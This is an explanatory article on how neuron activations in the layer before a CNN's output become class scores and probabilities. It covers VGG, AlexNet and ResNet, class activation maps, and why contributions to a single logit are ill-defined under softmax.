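# Explaining image classifications by the neurons of the fully connected layer before the output

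## How a convolutional network classifies an image

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one class, such as "leopard" or "kitchen", from a fixed list. Many classifiers are convolutional neural networks, which are chains of layers. Each layer computes new numbers from those of the previous layer, using weights learned from labelled pictures. A layer consists of neurons (or units), and the number a neuron computes for an image is its activation. The layer before the output usually has between a few dozen and a few thousand neurons. For each class, the network multiplies their activations by weights and adds the products to get a score. It then converts the scores into probabilities.

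Researchers often start explaining a classification with the neurons in the fully connected layer before the output. They try to determine what each neuron responds to, such as spotted fur or a kitchen sink, and how much it added to the score of the chosen class. How far to trust such an explanation depends largely on how the network produces the numbers behind it, which is easiest to see by following one image through a network.

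### From pixels to probabilities

VGG16 is a convenient example because its layers are uniform. Simonyan and Zisserman (2014) introduced the VGG family in *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition* and trained it on part of ImageNet, a collection of labelled web photographs. That part has about 1.3 million training images in 1,000 classes. Suppose the input is a picture of a leopard. Preprocessing crops it to 224 by 224 pixels and subtracts the average colour of the training set. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, so the network starts from 150,528 numbers.

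The first layer is convolutional and has 64 filters. Each filter has 27 weights, covering a window of 3 by 3 pixels in all three colours, plus a constant called the bias. The filter slides across the picture one pixel at a time. At each position, the network multiplies the 27 values under the window by the 27 weights, then adds up the products and the bias. The results form a grid of 224 by 224 numbers, called a channel or feature map, with high values wherever the picture resembles the filter's pattern. Because a filter keeps the same weights at every position, the whole layer has only 64 × 28 = 1,792 parameters, the figure in the VGG16 layer table of *Deep Learning for Visual Recognition* (2016), a master's thesis.

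*ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, by Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, shows the 96 filters learned by the first layer of AlexNet, the network that won the 2012 ImageNet competition. They are mostly stripes of various widths and orientations, along with blobs of colour.

The network then applies the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, to the weighted sum. This function, max(0, x), replaces every negative number with zero and leaves the rest unchanged. Some nonlinear step is necessary because a stack of purely linear layers is equivalent to a single linear layer. Krizhevsky and colleagues preferred the ReLU because networks train faster with it; a small test network with ReLUs reached 25% training error six times faster than one with the older tanh function. The ReLU also makes activations easier to read, since they are never negative and are exactly zero for many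 images.

Later convolutional layers work in the same way, except that their filters are applied to all the channels of the previous layer instead of three colours. Each value also depends on a larger patch of the image. In the second layer the patch is 5 by 5 pixels, and with three such layers in a row it would be 7 by 7. Pooling enlarges the patch much faster. In VGG16, max-pooling divides each channel into squares of 2 by 2 values and keeps only the largest value in each square, which halves the width and height. The network does this five times, so the channels shrink from 224 by 224 values to 7 by 7, while their number grows from 64 to 512.

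By this point the network has turned the leopard image into 512 channels of 7 by 7 values, or 25,088 numbers. It lays them out in one long row and passes them to a fully connected layer, also called a dense layer, in which every neuron receives a weighted sum of all the outputs of the previous layer. This layer has 4,096 neurons, each with its own weight for each of the 25,088 numbers, so it holds about 103 million of VGG16's 138 million parameters. A second fully connected layer of 4,096 neurons follows. This is the penultimate layer, the last one before the class scores.

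The final linear step is the decision layer. For each class c, it multiplies the activation h_i of every penultimate neuron i by a weight w_ci, adds the products, and adds a bias b_c to give the class's logit, z_c. VGG16 applies no ReLU to the logits, so they can be negative, unlike the penultimate activations. The softmax function then exponentiates the 1,000 logits and divides each exponential by their total, which gives probabilities that sum to one. The next most probable classes can also be informative. When Krizhevsky and colleagues showed AlexNet an image of a leopard, the other labels among its five most probable were all kinds of cat.

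AlexNet's main results come from averaging the softmax outputs for ten versions of each image (four corner crops, a central crop, and the mirror images of all five), which lowered the error rate on the most probable label from 39.0% to 37.5%. An explanation from activations normally concerns a single pass through the network, so it may explain a slightly different prediction from the one counted in the published error rate.

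### Which neurons count as "fully connected layer neurons"

The phrase means different things in different networks, and papers do not always stop to say which.

In AlexNet and VGG, the fully connected layer before the output is fc7. AlexNet has five convolutional layers followed by three fully connected layers, called fc6, fc7 and fc8, and the same names are commonly used for VGG. Layers fc6 and fc7 have 4,096 neurons each. Layer fc8 has 1,000 units, one per class, and its weights are the decision layer. An explanation in terms of "fully connected neurons" could therefore refer to fc6 or fc7, but only fc7 feeds the class scores directly. Both networks use dropout on fc6 and fc7 during training, which sets each neuron's output to zero with probability one half each time the network processes an image. Krizhevsky and colleagues argued that this makes neurons more robust, since no neuron can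 depend on particular others being present.

ResNet has no fc6 or fc7. *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) describes networks of up to 152 layers for ImageNet, built from blocks that add their input to their output. The networks end with global average pooling and a single fully connected layer. In ResNet-50, the last convolutional stage produces 2,048 channels of 7 by 7 values. Global average pooling replaces each channel with the mean of its 49 values, and the fully connected layer computes the 1,000 class scores directly from these 2,048 means. Strictly, the neurons of this layer are the 1,000 output units, but the neurons that people explain are its inputs, the channel means.

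Averaging whole channels goes back to *Network In Network* (2013), which proposed it to replace fully connected layers because these tend to overfit, meaning they fit the training images too closely to work well on new ones. That design had one channel per class and sent the averages directly into the softmax. ResNet kept the averaging but added a layer of weights after it, so its channels need not correspond to classes.

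Averaging also discards position. A channel with the value 9.8 at one place and zero at the other 48 has a mean of 0.2, and so does a channel with the value 0.2 everywhere. The decision layer therefore receives the same value for a small, strong match as for a faint one spread over the whole picture. By contrast, a neuron in VGG's fc6 has a separate weight for each of the 49 positions in a channel, so it can respond differently to a spotted patch at the top left and one at the bottom right.

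The remaining design takes a pretrained network and adds a small dense layer before a new set of classes. Dalal, Sarker and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining Deep Learning Hidden Neuron Activations using Concept Induction*, fine-tuned ResNet50V2, a revised ResNet, on 6,187 photographs from ADE20K, a collection of scenes with detailed object annotations. The network sorts pictures into ten scene classes, including bathroom, kitchen, highway and skyscraper, and it classified 87.5% of the validation images correctly. It has a dense layer of 64 neurons before the ten outputs. The researchers chose to explain the 29 neurons with an activation above zero on more than half of 1,370 test images. They left out the dropout layer between the dense layer and the outputs because it only blocks some neurons and passes the others on unchanged.

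Researchers still use this set-up. Dalal, Rayan and colleagues (2024) kept the 64 neurons and the ten scenes in *On the Value of Labeled Data and Symbolic Methods*, and *Toward a Neurosymbolic Understanding of Hidden Neuron Activations* (2026) is the journal version of that line of work. Sen Sarma, Akkamahadevi and Hitzler (2026) used another pretrained network, InceptionV3, and ten scenes from a different collection, SUN2012, in *A Case Study on Concept Induction for Neuron-Level Interpretability in CNN*. *Do CNNs Internally Represent Real and Fake Images Differently?* (2026) compares how strongly 64 such neurons respond to photographs and to AI-generated images.

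| Network | Neurons just before the class scores | What one activation is | Classes | Weights in the decision layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, VGG16 | 4,096 (fc7) | ReLU of a weighted sum over all of fc6 | 1,000 | 4,096,000 |
| ResNet-50 | 2,048 | mean of one 7 × 7 channel | 1,000 | 2,048,000 |
| ResNet50V2 with an added dense layer | 64 | output of one neuron in the added layer | 10 | 640 |

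The gap in the last column matters in practice because a person could read 640 weights in an afternoon, but two million are too many to read. However, the 64 neurons were trained on a few thousand pictures in ten classes, so findings about them may not hold for the 2,048 channels of a network trained on all of ImageNet.

Even so, the last step is the same in every row. In *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021) describe a deep network as a feature extractor followed by a linear decision layer, and call the inputs to that layer deep features. On this view, it matters little whether the features come from a dense layer or an average over a channel.

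The word "neuron" is also used loosely for convolutional layers. Krizhevsky and colleagues count 650,000 neurons in AlexNet, treating every position in every channel as a separate neuron. People who interpret networks more often treat a whole channel as one neuron, as Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) do with the 256 filters of AlexNet's last convolutional layer in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*. A channel then needs a rule that reduces its grid to one number per image, such as taking the average or the maximum. ResNet has such a rule built in.

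### What training gives a meaning to

Unlike a hidden neuron (any neuron between the input and the output), an output unit has a meaning before training begins. This difference is central to explaining the network's classifications. Gale and colleagues describe how each unit in AlexNet's output layer, fc8, represents one category, and the target for an image is 1 for the correct class and 0 for every other class. If unit 289 stands for "leopard", that is because someone put leopard at that position in the list of classes.

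Training assigns no class or other target to individual hidden neurons. Their order is also arbitrary, since swapping two neurons in fc7, along with all their incoming and outgoing weights, leaves every class score unchanged. Hidden neurons still specialise, as Krizhevsky and colleagues found when they split AlexNet across two graphics processors. In every training run, the first-layer filters on one processor became largely indifferent to colour and those on the other largely colour-specific, though which processor developed which kind could vary between runs.

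The same thing happens closer to the output in the scene networks. Dalal, Rayan and colleagues trained theirs on scene names alone and used the object annotations of ADE20K only later, to search for neuron labels. If one of the 64 neurons responds to sinks, it learned to do so without a "sink" label, presumably because sinks helped to distinguish kitchens and bathrooms from highways.

The cross-entropy loss drives this specialisation. For one image, it is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct class. Each training step adjusts all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers this loss. In the decision layer, the step raises the weight from an active neuron to the correct class and lowers its weights to the other classes, in proportion to the neuron's activation and to the error in each class's probability. The same step pushes the neuron's activation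 on that image up if its weight to the correct class exceeds its average weight over all classes, with each class counted in proportion to its current probability, and down if that weight is below the average.

Suppose the network gives the leopard picture a probability of 0.7 for "leopard" and 0.2 for "jaguar", and some neuron has an activation of 2. The errors are 0.3 and 0.2, so the neuron's leopard weight rises by 0.6 times the step size and its jaguar weight falls by 0.4 times the step size. A neuron with an activation of zero contributes nothing to the scores for this picture, and training on the picture does not change its decision weights.

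Neurons and decision weights therefore grow up together, and late in training the match between them can become very close. Papyan and colleagues (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, gave this late regime its name. As *On the Role of Neural Collapse in Transfer Learning* (2021) summarises the finding, the penultimate activations of training images from one class gather around their class average, and the decision layer comes to behave like a rule that picks the class with the nearest average. *Neural Collapse by Design* (2026) adds the condition that the classes be balanced and puts the alignment as an equation: the weights of class c, taken as a list, equal the average activations of class c times some positive constant. (These averages are usually measured from the overall mean across classes.)

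That is the ideal limit, and ordinary training need not reach it. The same paper points out that shrinking the decision weights and enlarging the activations to match changes no logit, so standard training can drift in that direction and lower its loss without ever reaching full collapse. Single neurons can be rescaled in the same way. Doubling a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and bias while halving its outgoing weights doubles its activations but leaves the network's outputs unchanged. So neither a large activation nor a large outgoing weight means much without the other. Collapse also describes the activations of a class as a whole. It does not determine what an individual neuron responds to, or whether that neuron responds to any one thing a person could name.

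For any picture, a researcher can read off the exact value of every penultimate activation and every decision weight, but must work out afterwards what the neurons mean. What can the researcher learn about a classification from these values?

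## Why the layer before the output is chosen

A researcher can read exact activations from any layer, and VGG16 has 15 layers of neurons before the class scores. Yet many explanations use only the last one. The arguments for this choice vary in strength, and some apply only to certain networks.

### One linear step from the class scores

The best argument for choosing this layer is that the decision layer after it is linear, so neuron i adds exactly w_ci h_i to the logit of class c, regardless of the other neurons' activations. Wong and colleagues build their method on this fact. In *Salient Imagenet*, Singla and Feizi (2021) also study the neurons just before the logits, and rank them for each class by average activation times weight.

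Neurons further back have no such fixed share, because the effect of each one depends on the other neurons in its layer. Suppose the weighted sum entering a neuron in fc7 is −3, which the ReLU turns into zero. If an fc6 neuron adds 2 to this sum, the result is −1 and the output is still zero. But if other fc6 neurons had already raised the sum to zero, the same 2 would pass through in full.

The argument is exact for logits in every network described so far, but it does not apply to probabilities, because the softmax combines the logits of all classes. It also gives no reason to think that the neurons mean anything to a person, since the activations of unreadable neurons would add up in the same way.

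### Objects rather than edges

Dalal and colleagues chose their 64-neuron dense layer because its neurons were likely to respond to higher-level features. Citing *Feature Visualization* (2017), by Olah and colleagues, they write that early layers respond to lines, stripes, textures and colours, while layers near the output respond to features such as faces, boxes and roads. They also chose it because they take their neuron labels from a hierarchy of about 2 million Wikipedia categories, which suits the higher-level features better.

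Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) systematically tested the difference between layers in *Network Dissection*. They compared every channel in AlexNet's five convolutional layers with 1,197 visual concepts, using images labeled mostly at the pixel level. For each channel, they found the activation level it exceeds at only 0.5% of positions. They enlarged the channel's grid to the size of the image and marked the region above that level. To calculate the intersection over union, they divided the area shared by this region and the concept by the total area covered by either. A channel counted as a detector if this ratio exceeded 0.04, which is a lenient standard because two regions of equal size reach it when they share about 8% of their area.

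Colours and textures dominated the first two layers, while more objects and parts appeared in the fifth. The extended version of the study, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017), also reports what people saw in the channels of an AlexNet trained on scenes. Raters described each channel from the image patches that activated it most, and other raters checked the descriptions.

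| AlexNet layer | Channels | Channels with a confirmed description | Colour or texture | Material | Object, part or scene |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 96 | 57 | 55 | 0 | 2 |
| conv2 | 256 | 126 | 98 | 2 | 26 |
| conv3 | 384 | 247 | 108 | 2 | 137 |
| conv4 | 384 | 258 | 91 | 9 | 158 |
| conv5 | 256 | 194 | 35 | 8 | 151 |

People described 2 of 57 channels in the first layer (conv1) as objects, parts or scenes, and 151 of 194 in the fifth (conv5). The automatic labels also improved with depth, with raters accepting 37% of them in conv1 and 71% in conv5. Some of that improvement is probably due to the labelling vocabulary, which contains 584 kinds of object but only 47 textures and 11 colours. The human descriptions did not depend on this vocabulary, so they are better evidence for the trend.

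The same thing happens in VGG16. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) examined a version trained to recognise 365 kinds of scene. Channels in the last convolutional layer, conv5_3, matched 51 object classes and 22 object parts, compared with 28 and 25 two layers earlier. One conv5_3 channel responded to airplanes, although the training labels named only scenes. A threshold on its highest activation distinguished airplanes from other objects in ImageNet with 85.6% balanced accuracy (guessing would give 50%).

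What a layer's channels detect depends on how the network was trained as well as on the layer's depth. In the extended study, Zhou and colleagues also examined AlexNets trained without human labels, for example by solving jigsaw puzzles made from images. The fifth layer of these networks had many texture detectors but relatively few object detectors. Batch normalisation, a common technique that rescales activations during training, also reduced the number of concepts that AlexNet's channels matched.

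A more serious gap is that all these comparisons cover only convolutional layers. The method compares a grid of activations with labelled pixels, and fc6 and fc7 have no such grid. For ResNet the evidence is fairly direct, because its penultimate neurons are averages of the last convolutional channels. The extended study also found more object and scene detectors in the higher layers of ResNet-152. For fc7, or for a dense layer added later, the argument is an extrapolation from the layers below.

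*Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) reran Network Dissection on ConvNeXt-base, a newer convolutional network, and on ViT-B/16, a transformer that processes an image as a sequence of patches. The labels were most stable across repeated runs for ViT-B/16 and least stable for ConvNeXt-base. This result compares networks, so it does not show whether the trend across layers holds in newer designs.

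### One number per neuron, and a manageable layer

A neuron in the layer before the output gives a single number for the whole image, which is easy to compare with a yes-or-no fact such as whether the image contains a sink. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025), which proposes a common framework for testing neuron labels, covers only units that output a single number and leaves out larger components that output several.

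Getting one number from each neuron is convenient, but it is hardly a reason to choose the layer before the output over other layers. The same framework accepts a convolutional channel or a weighted combination of neurons, as long as the result is one number. *Concept-Based Mechanistic Interpretability Using Structured Knowledge Graphs* (Chorna, Tarelkina and colleagues, 2025) averages each channel in every convolutional layer to treat convolutional and fully connected layers alike. It then trains a simple classifier on each layer's numbers to predict whether a concept is present.

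Whether the layer is small enough to inspect depends on the network. A layer of 64 neurons is, but Singla and Feizi found the 2,048 neurons in this layer of ResNet-50 too many to examine for every class. For 232 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, they kept the five neurons with the highest average contribution to the class, which gave 1,160 pairs of a neuron and a class. In AlexNet and VGG16, size is a reason to choose a different layer, because fc7 has 16 and 8 times as many neurons, respectively, as the last convolutional layer has channels.

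### What happens before the last layer

In VGG16, fc7 is the 15th of 16 layers of weights. An explanation based on its neurons can show which features the network added up, but not why it detected them. Suppose a neuron labelled "sink" adds 4 to the logit for "kitchen". The taps, the white ceramic or the tiles on the wall behind may have activated it. If the picture contains no sink, the mistake happened in an earlier layer, and the fc7 activations show only its result.

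*Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (Baccus, 2026) studies this earlier part of the computation using CODEC, a method that measures how hidden neurons in each layer contribute to the output. CODEC then uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to rebuild its input from a few active components, to find groups of contributions that occur together. In image classifiers, the contributions became sparser from layer to layer and formed a greater variety of patterns. Positive and negative effects on the output also became less correlated. The network therefore builds up the organisation visible in the last layer gradually, and a description of that layer alone doesn't show how.

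*Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* (Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, 2015) criticises earlier studies for the opposite mistake of analysing only the convolutional layers and ignoring the fully connected ones, which left their account of the network incomplete near the output.

### Getting location back

Penultimate activations do not record where in the picture a feature was. In networks that average each channel over its grid, a researcher can recover the location exactly, down to the resolution of the last grid, with the class activation map, which Zhou, Khosla and colleagues introduced.

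Let a_i(p) be the value of channel i at position p, and let N be the number of positions (49 for a 7 by 7 grid). The penultimate activation is the channel's average:

h_i = (1/N) Σ_p a_i(p)

Substituting this into the formula for the logit gives

z_c = b_c + Σ_i w_ci · (1/N) Σ_p a_i(p)

Both sums are finite and w_ci does not depend on position, so their order makes no difference. Adding over channels first gives

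z_c = b_c + (1/N) Σ_p M_c(p), where M_c(p) = Σ_i w_ci a_i(p)

The grid of values M_c(p) is the class activation map for class c. Its average, plus the bias, is exactly the logit. (The original derivation uses sums instead of averages and sets the bias to zero, which changes nothing essential.)

Suppose a grid has only four positions. A channel for spots has the values 8, 0, 0, 0 and a channel for grass has 0, 2, 2, 4, so both average 2. If their weights to "leopard" are 1.5 and −0.5 and the bias is zero, the logit is 3 − 1 = 2. The class activation map is 12, −1, −1, −2, whose average equals the logit. The map also shows that all the support for "leopard" came from the first position.

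To display a map, the researcher enlarges it to the size of the image. Different classes give different maps of the same image. In one photograph of a domed building, the map for "dome" highlighted the round upper part, and the map for "palace" highlighted the flat lower part.

Zhou and colleagues tested the maps by using them to draw boxes around objects, with networks trained without boxes. Their version of GoogLeNet, another ImageNet classifier, made five guesses per image, and for 43.0% of the validation images no guess had both the right class and a good box. A method that traces the class score back to individual pixels failed for 50.6%. On the separate test set, with more elaborate rules for choosing boxes, the error fell to 37.1%. An AlexNet trained with boxes had an error of 34.2%, and a GoogLeNet trained with boxes 26.7%.

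These results show that the maps often highlight the object, but they are weaker evidence that the maps explain the decision. If a network recognised boats by the water around them, an accurate map would highlight the water, and its box would score badly. Enlarging the map also introduces some error, because each position in the last grid depends on a large patch of the picture, and what activated it may not be at the centre of that patch.

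A neural activation map is the grid of a single neuron's channel, a_i(p), whose average is h_i, rather than a sum over all the channels. Multiplying the grid by w_ci shows where that neuron's contribution to class c came from. Singla and Feizi lay these maps over images as heatmaps. In one of their examples, the heatmap showed that a neuron responded to the ground and not to the water or the sky. In another, the heatmap covered both a cougar and some wires, and they could tell that the neuron responded to the wires only after they altered the image to increase the neuron's activation.

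Location can also help explain a mistake. In their extended study of Network Dissection, Zhou, Bau and colleagues trained a linear classifier of human actions on the averaged channels of a ResNet-152. They ranked the channels by weight times activation and mapped where the highest-ranked ones responded. For a picture that the classifier correctly labelled "fishing", these channels were labelled person, tree, river and water. The classifier mislabelled a picture of gardening as "cutting vegetables", and the map showed that a table detector had responded to the ground.

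### Why this fails for fc6 and fc7

The order of the sums can be changed only if every step between the grid and the logit is linear. VGG16 has two ReLUs in between, one in fc6 and one in fc7, and each acts on a total that already combines all positions. Suppose an fc6 neuron receives +5 from the top left of the grid and −4 from the bottom right, so its activation is 1. Without the bottom right it would be 5, and without the top left it would be 0. There is no unique way to divide the activation of 1 between the two places.

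One can still split an fc6 neuron's weighted sum by position before the ReLU. But that does not give the neuron's share of a class score, because fc7 lies between fc6 and the class scores. The neurons in fc7 receive only the outputs of fc6, which have no positions.

Zhou, Khosla and colleagues avoided the problem by changing the networks. They removed the fully connected layers before the output, added a convolutional layer with 1,024 channels, averaged each channel over all positions and trained the modified networks further on ImageNet. This raised VGG's error on the most probable class from 31.2% to 33.4%, and AlexNet's from 42.6% to 51.1%. Adding two more convolutional layers reduced AlexNet's error to 44.9%. The maps explain the modified network, which may use different features from the original.

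Another option is Grad-CAM, which Dalal and colleagues describe as a generalisation of class activation maps to a wider range of networks. It uses gradients, which measure how much the class score changes when each channel changes very slightly. Grad-CAM produces a map for VGG16 without retraining, but the map no longer adds up exactly to the logit, because a gradient describes only small changes.

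### Convolutional channels and output units as alternatives

The main alternative is the last convolutional layer. Its channels preserve where features appear in the image, and researchers have tested what these channels respond to more thoroughly than they have tested fc7's neurons. Individual channels also seem to be sensible units, since random mixtures of AlexNet's conv5 channels matched 80% fewer concepts than the individual channels did.

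In VGG16, however, a researcher has to measure a channel's effect by experiment. Bau and colleagues (2020) set selected conv5_3 channels to zero and ran the network again. The four channels that mattered most for "ski resort" responded to snow, mountains, houses and trees. When all four were removed, the network's accuracy at telling ski resorts from other scenes fell from 81.4% to 64.0%, where guessing would give 50%. Removing the 20 most important channels lowered it to 53.5%, while accuracy over all 365 classes fell only from 53.3% to 52.6%.

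This is good evidence that the decision depends on those channels, but it does not divide the logit among them, because their effects pass through fc6 and fc7 and can depend on one another. With VGG16, a researcher therefore has to choose between channels with known positions and neurons with exact contributions. With ResNet, a researcher can have both, because each neuron in the layer before the output is the average of one channel.

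The other alternative is to use the output units, whose meaning is certain and which are closer to the decision than any hidden neuron. But their scores are what needs explaining. A high score for "leopard" doesn't show whether it came from the spots, the shape of the head or the grass in the background.

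## How neuron activations become class scores and probabilities

A neuron in the layer before the output affects the classification through a weighted sum for each class, followed by the softmax. Part of what the neuron adds to a class score may have no effect on the probabilities.

### From activations to probabilities

For an image with activations h_i, the decision layer computes the logit of each class c as

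z_c = b_c + Σ_i w_ci h_i

and the softmax turns the logits into probabilities:

p_c = exp(z_c) / Σ_k exp(z_k)

The sum in the denominator covers every class k, including c. Exponentials are always positive, so even a class with a very negative logit has a probability above zero.

A small example network has three classes and three neurons, which respond to stripes, hooves and grass. All biases are zero. For one picture, the activations are 2 for stripes, 3 for hooves and 1 for grass. The table gives each contribution as weight times activation.

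| Class | Stripes | Hooves | Grass | Logit | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zebra | 2 × 2 = 4 | 1 × 3 = 3 | 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 | 7.2 | 0.957 |
| Horse | 0 × 2 = 0 | 1.2 × 3 = 3.6 | 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 | 4.1 | 0.043 |
| Car | 0 × 2 = 0 | −0.5 × 3 = −1.5 | 0 × 1 = 0 | −1.5 | 0.0002 |

The exponentials of the three logits are about 1,339.4, 60.3 and 0.2. They add up to about 1,400, so the probability of zebra is 1,339.4 / 1,400 = 0.957.

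The hooves neuron slightly lowered the probability of zebra, even though the 3.0 it added to the zebra logit makes it look like one of the main reasons for the classification. It added even more to the horse logit. Without it, the probability of zebra would be 0.962.

### The margin between two classes

The ratio of two class probabilities shows what went wrong with the hooves. Both probabilities have the same denominator, which cancels:

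p_c / p_k = exp(z_c) / exp(z_k) = exp(z_c − z_k)

Taking the logarithm and writing out the logits gives

log(p_c / p_k) = z_c − z_k = (b_c − b_k) + Σ_i (w_ci − w_ki) h_i

The difference z_c − z_k is the margin between the two classes. Neuron i affects the choice between c and k only through the term (w_ci − w_ki) h_i. If its weights to both classes are equal, it has no effect on that choice, however much it adds to each logit.

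In the example, the margin of zebra over horse is 3.1, which makes zebra about 22 times as probable as horse. Stripes contribute +4, hooves −0.6 and grass −0.3. The margin of zebra over car is 8.7, with +4 from stripes, +4.5 from hooves and +0.2 from grass. Hooves are the strongest evidence for zebra over car but count against zebra when the alternative is horse, so whether they supported the classification depends on the alternative class.

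Real classes often share features in this way. *Why Not Other Classes?* (Wang and Wang, 2022) criticizes explanations of a single class because features important for one class may also be important for others. *A New Method to Visualize Deep Neural Networks* (Zintgraf, Cohen and Welling, 2016) gives an example from AlexNet, whose three most probable classes for a picture of an elephant were all kinds of elephant. Zintgraf and colleagues replaced small patches of the picture with plausible substitutes and mapped how the outputs changed. The maps for the three logits looked much alike, since the same characteristics identify every kind of elephant. The maps for the three probabilities differed, and showed that the network had used the ears to tell the classes apart.

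Zintgraf and colleagues also point out a drawback of probabilities. A class's probability may drop because there is less evidence for that class or because another class has become more likely. In the zebra example, a stronger grass activation raises the zebra logit but lowers the probability of zebra, because it raises the horse logit more.

### The same probabilities from different contributions

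Contributions to a single class have a deeper problem, which is that the network's probabilities do not determine them. Choose any number v_i for each neuron, and add it to that neuron's weight for every class. The new logit of class c is

z′_c = b_c + Σ_i (w_ci + v_i) h_i = z_c + t, where t = Σ_i v_i h_i

The number t can differ from image to image, but for any one image it is the same for all classes. The softmax then gives

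exp(z_c + t) / Σ_k exp(z_k + t) = exp(t) exp(z_c) / (exp(t) Σ_k exp(z_k)) = p_c

Every contribution has changed by v_i h_i, and every probability is the same as before.

Suppose we subtract 2 from each class's weight for stripes in the example. The weights for zebra, horse and car become 0, −2 and −2, and the logits become 3.2, 0.1 and −5.5. The probability of zebra is still 0.957, but stripes now contribute nothing to its logit, and hooves contribute 3.0 of the 3.2. Judging by contributions, stripes were the main reason for "zebra" in the original network and played no part in the altered one, even though the two networks give identical probabilities for every picture.

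The margins are also identical. Stripes now add 0 to zebra and −4 to horse, so they still account for +4 of the difference. The converse also holds if the neurons stay the same and are not rotated into new combinations. If two decision layers give the same probabilities for all activations, their margins must also match for all activations, and so must every difference w_ci − w_ki. The probabilities therefore determine how much a neuron contributes to the difference between two classes, but not how much it contributes to any single class.

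Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, generalize the argument by adding an arbitrary function of the image to all logits. They conclude that individual logits are "meaningless on their own". Yet explanations computed from single logits often look sensible. They hypothesize that this is because a logit also reflects how typical the image is of its class. In experiments on small photographs in 100 classes, training that strengthened this connection made the explanations clearer but lowered accuracy from 78.0% to 72.2%. If they are right, a single logit can contain information about the image, but not necessarily about why the network chose one class over another.

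Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, demonstrated the problem on VGG19, a slightly deeper version of VGG16. They summed the activations in the top left corner of the last pooling layer, multiplied the total by ten and added the result to every logit. The network's probabilities did not change, but Grad-CAM maps computed from the logits now highlighted the top left corner of the picture, whether the class was a soccer ball or a maze. Maps computed from the probabilities stayed the same.

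This change by Lerma and Lucas shows that someone could alter a network's explanations without anyone noticing a difference in its outputs. Training on the usual loss would not undo the change, because the loss depends only on the probabilities. Since Lerma and Lucas made the change by hand, it does not show that trained networks have large common shifts.

### Choosing what to compare with

The simplest remedy is to name the class being compared against. *Contrastive Explanations in Neural Networks* (2020) phrases the question as "Why P, rather than Q?" For the neurons before the output, the answer is the list of terms (w_ci − w_ki) h_i, which add up exactly to the margin when the difference in biases is included. Any number v_i added to both weights cancels. The natural choice for Q is usually the second most probable class, or the correct class if the network made a mistake.

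Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, used such a contrast to test their method, DeepLIFT. DeepLIFT traces an output back through the network and measures each neuron's effect relative to its activation on a reference input. To turn a handwritten 8 into a 3 or a 6, they scored each pixel for 8 and for the target digit, subtracted one score from the other and erased up to 20% of the pixels. They started with the largest differences, so pixels that supported both digits equally had no priority. They judged the result by how far the margin between the two digits had moved.

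With 1,000 classes, though, there are 999 possible rivals. Shrikumar and colleagues offer a remedy that needs no named rival, which is to subtract a neuron's mean contribution over all classes:

C′_ci = w_ci h_i − (1/n) Σ_k w_ki h_i = (w_ci − w̄_i) h_i

Here n is the number of classes and w̄_i is the neuron's average weight. Adding v_i to all of the neuron's weights also adds v_i to their average, so C′_ci does not change. Their justification is the same shift argument, that subtracting the same number from every logit leaves the softmax output unchanged.

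In the zebra example, the average weights are about 0.67 for stripes, 0.57 for hooves and 0.23 for grass. The mean-centred contributions to zebra are then 2.67, 1.3 and −0.03. They add up to 3.93, the amount by which the zebra logit exceeds the average logit.

These values depend on the list of classes, though not on an arbitrary shift. Hooves contribute +1.3 to zebra because the average includes car, which has a negative hooves weight. If we replace car with a donkey class that has the same hooves weight as horse, the contribution falls to −0.4, although the picture and the zebra weights stay the same. In a network trained on ImageNet, most classes have nothing to do with zebras, so a mean-centred contribution mostly explains why the picture is classified as a zebra rather than some unrelated object. For a close decision, it is more informative to compare zebra with a specific rival class.

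### What weight decay does to the average weight

Training often removes most of the common part of the weights as a side effect. For an image whose correct class is y, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the weight w_ci is (p_c − 1) h_i if c = y and p_c h_i otherwise. Since the probabilities sum to one, these gradients sum to zero over the classes.

In the leopard example, the neuron's leopard weight rose by 0.6 times the step size and its jaguar weight fell by 0.4 times the step size. The other 998 classes shared the remaining probability of 0.1, so their weights fell by a total of 0.2 times the step size. The increase equals the total decrease, so the neuron's average weight did not change. Ordinary gradient descent therefore keeps each neuron's average decision weight at its starting value throughout training.

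Weight decay is a common addition to training that shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step. If η is the learning rate and λ the strength of the decay, then

Σ_c w_ci (after the step) = (1 − ηλ) Σ_c w_ci (before the step)

The loss gradient restores the differences between classes that the network needs but doesn't change the sum, so the sum shrinks towards zero. The mean weight vector, which lists the average weight for each neuron, shrinks too.

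Weight decay corresponds to a penalty on the squares of the weights, and adding the same number to all of a neuron's class weights can lower this penalty without changing the loss. The stripes weights 2, 0 and 0 have squares that add up to 4. Subtracting their mean gives 1.33, −0.67 and −0.67, whose squares add up to 2.67, the smallest total that any such shift can give.

In *Neural Mechanics* (2020), Kunin, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues derived the exponential decay of these sums and checked it on a VGG-16 trained on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. The measured sums followed the predicted curves almost perfectly and fell faster with stronger weight decay.

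So in a network trained long enough with weight decay, the raw contributions are already close to mean-centred. How long this takes depends on the learning rate and decay strength. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a decay strength of 0.0005, each step multiplies the sum by 0.99995, and about 14% of it remains after 40,000 steps. The sum usually starts small anyway, because the initial weights are random numbers centred on zero. But the balance between rises and falls may not hold for Adam, a training method that scales each weight's step separately.

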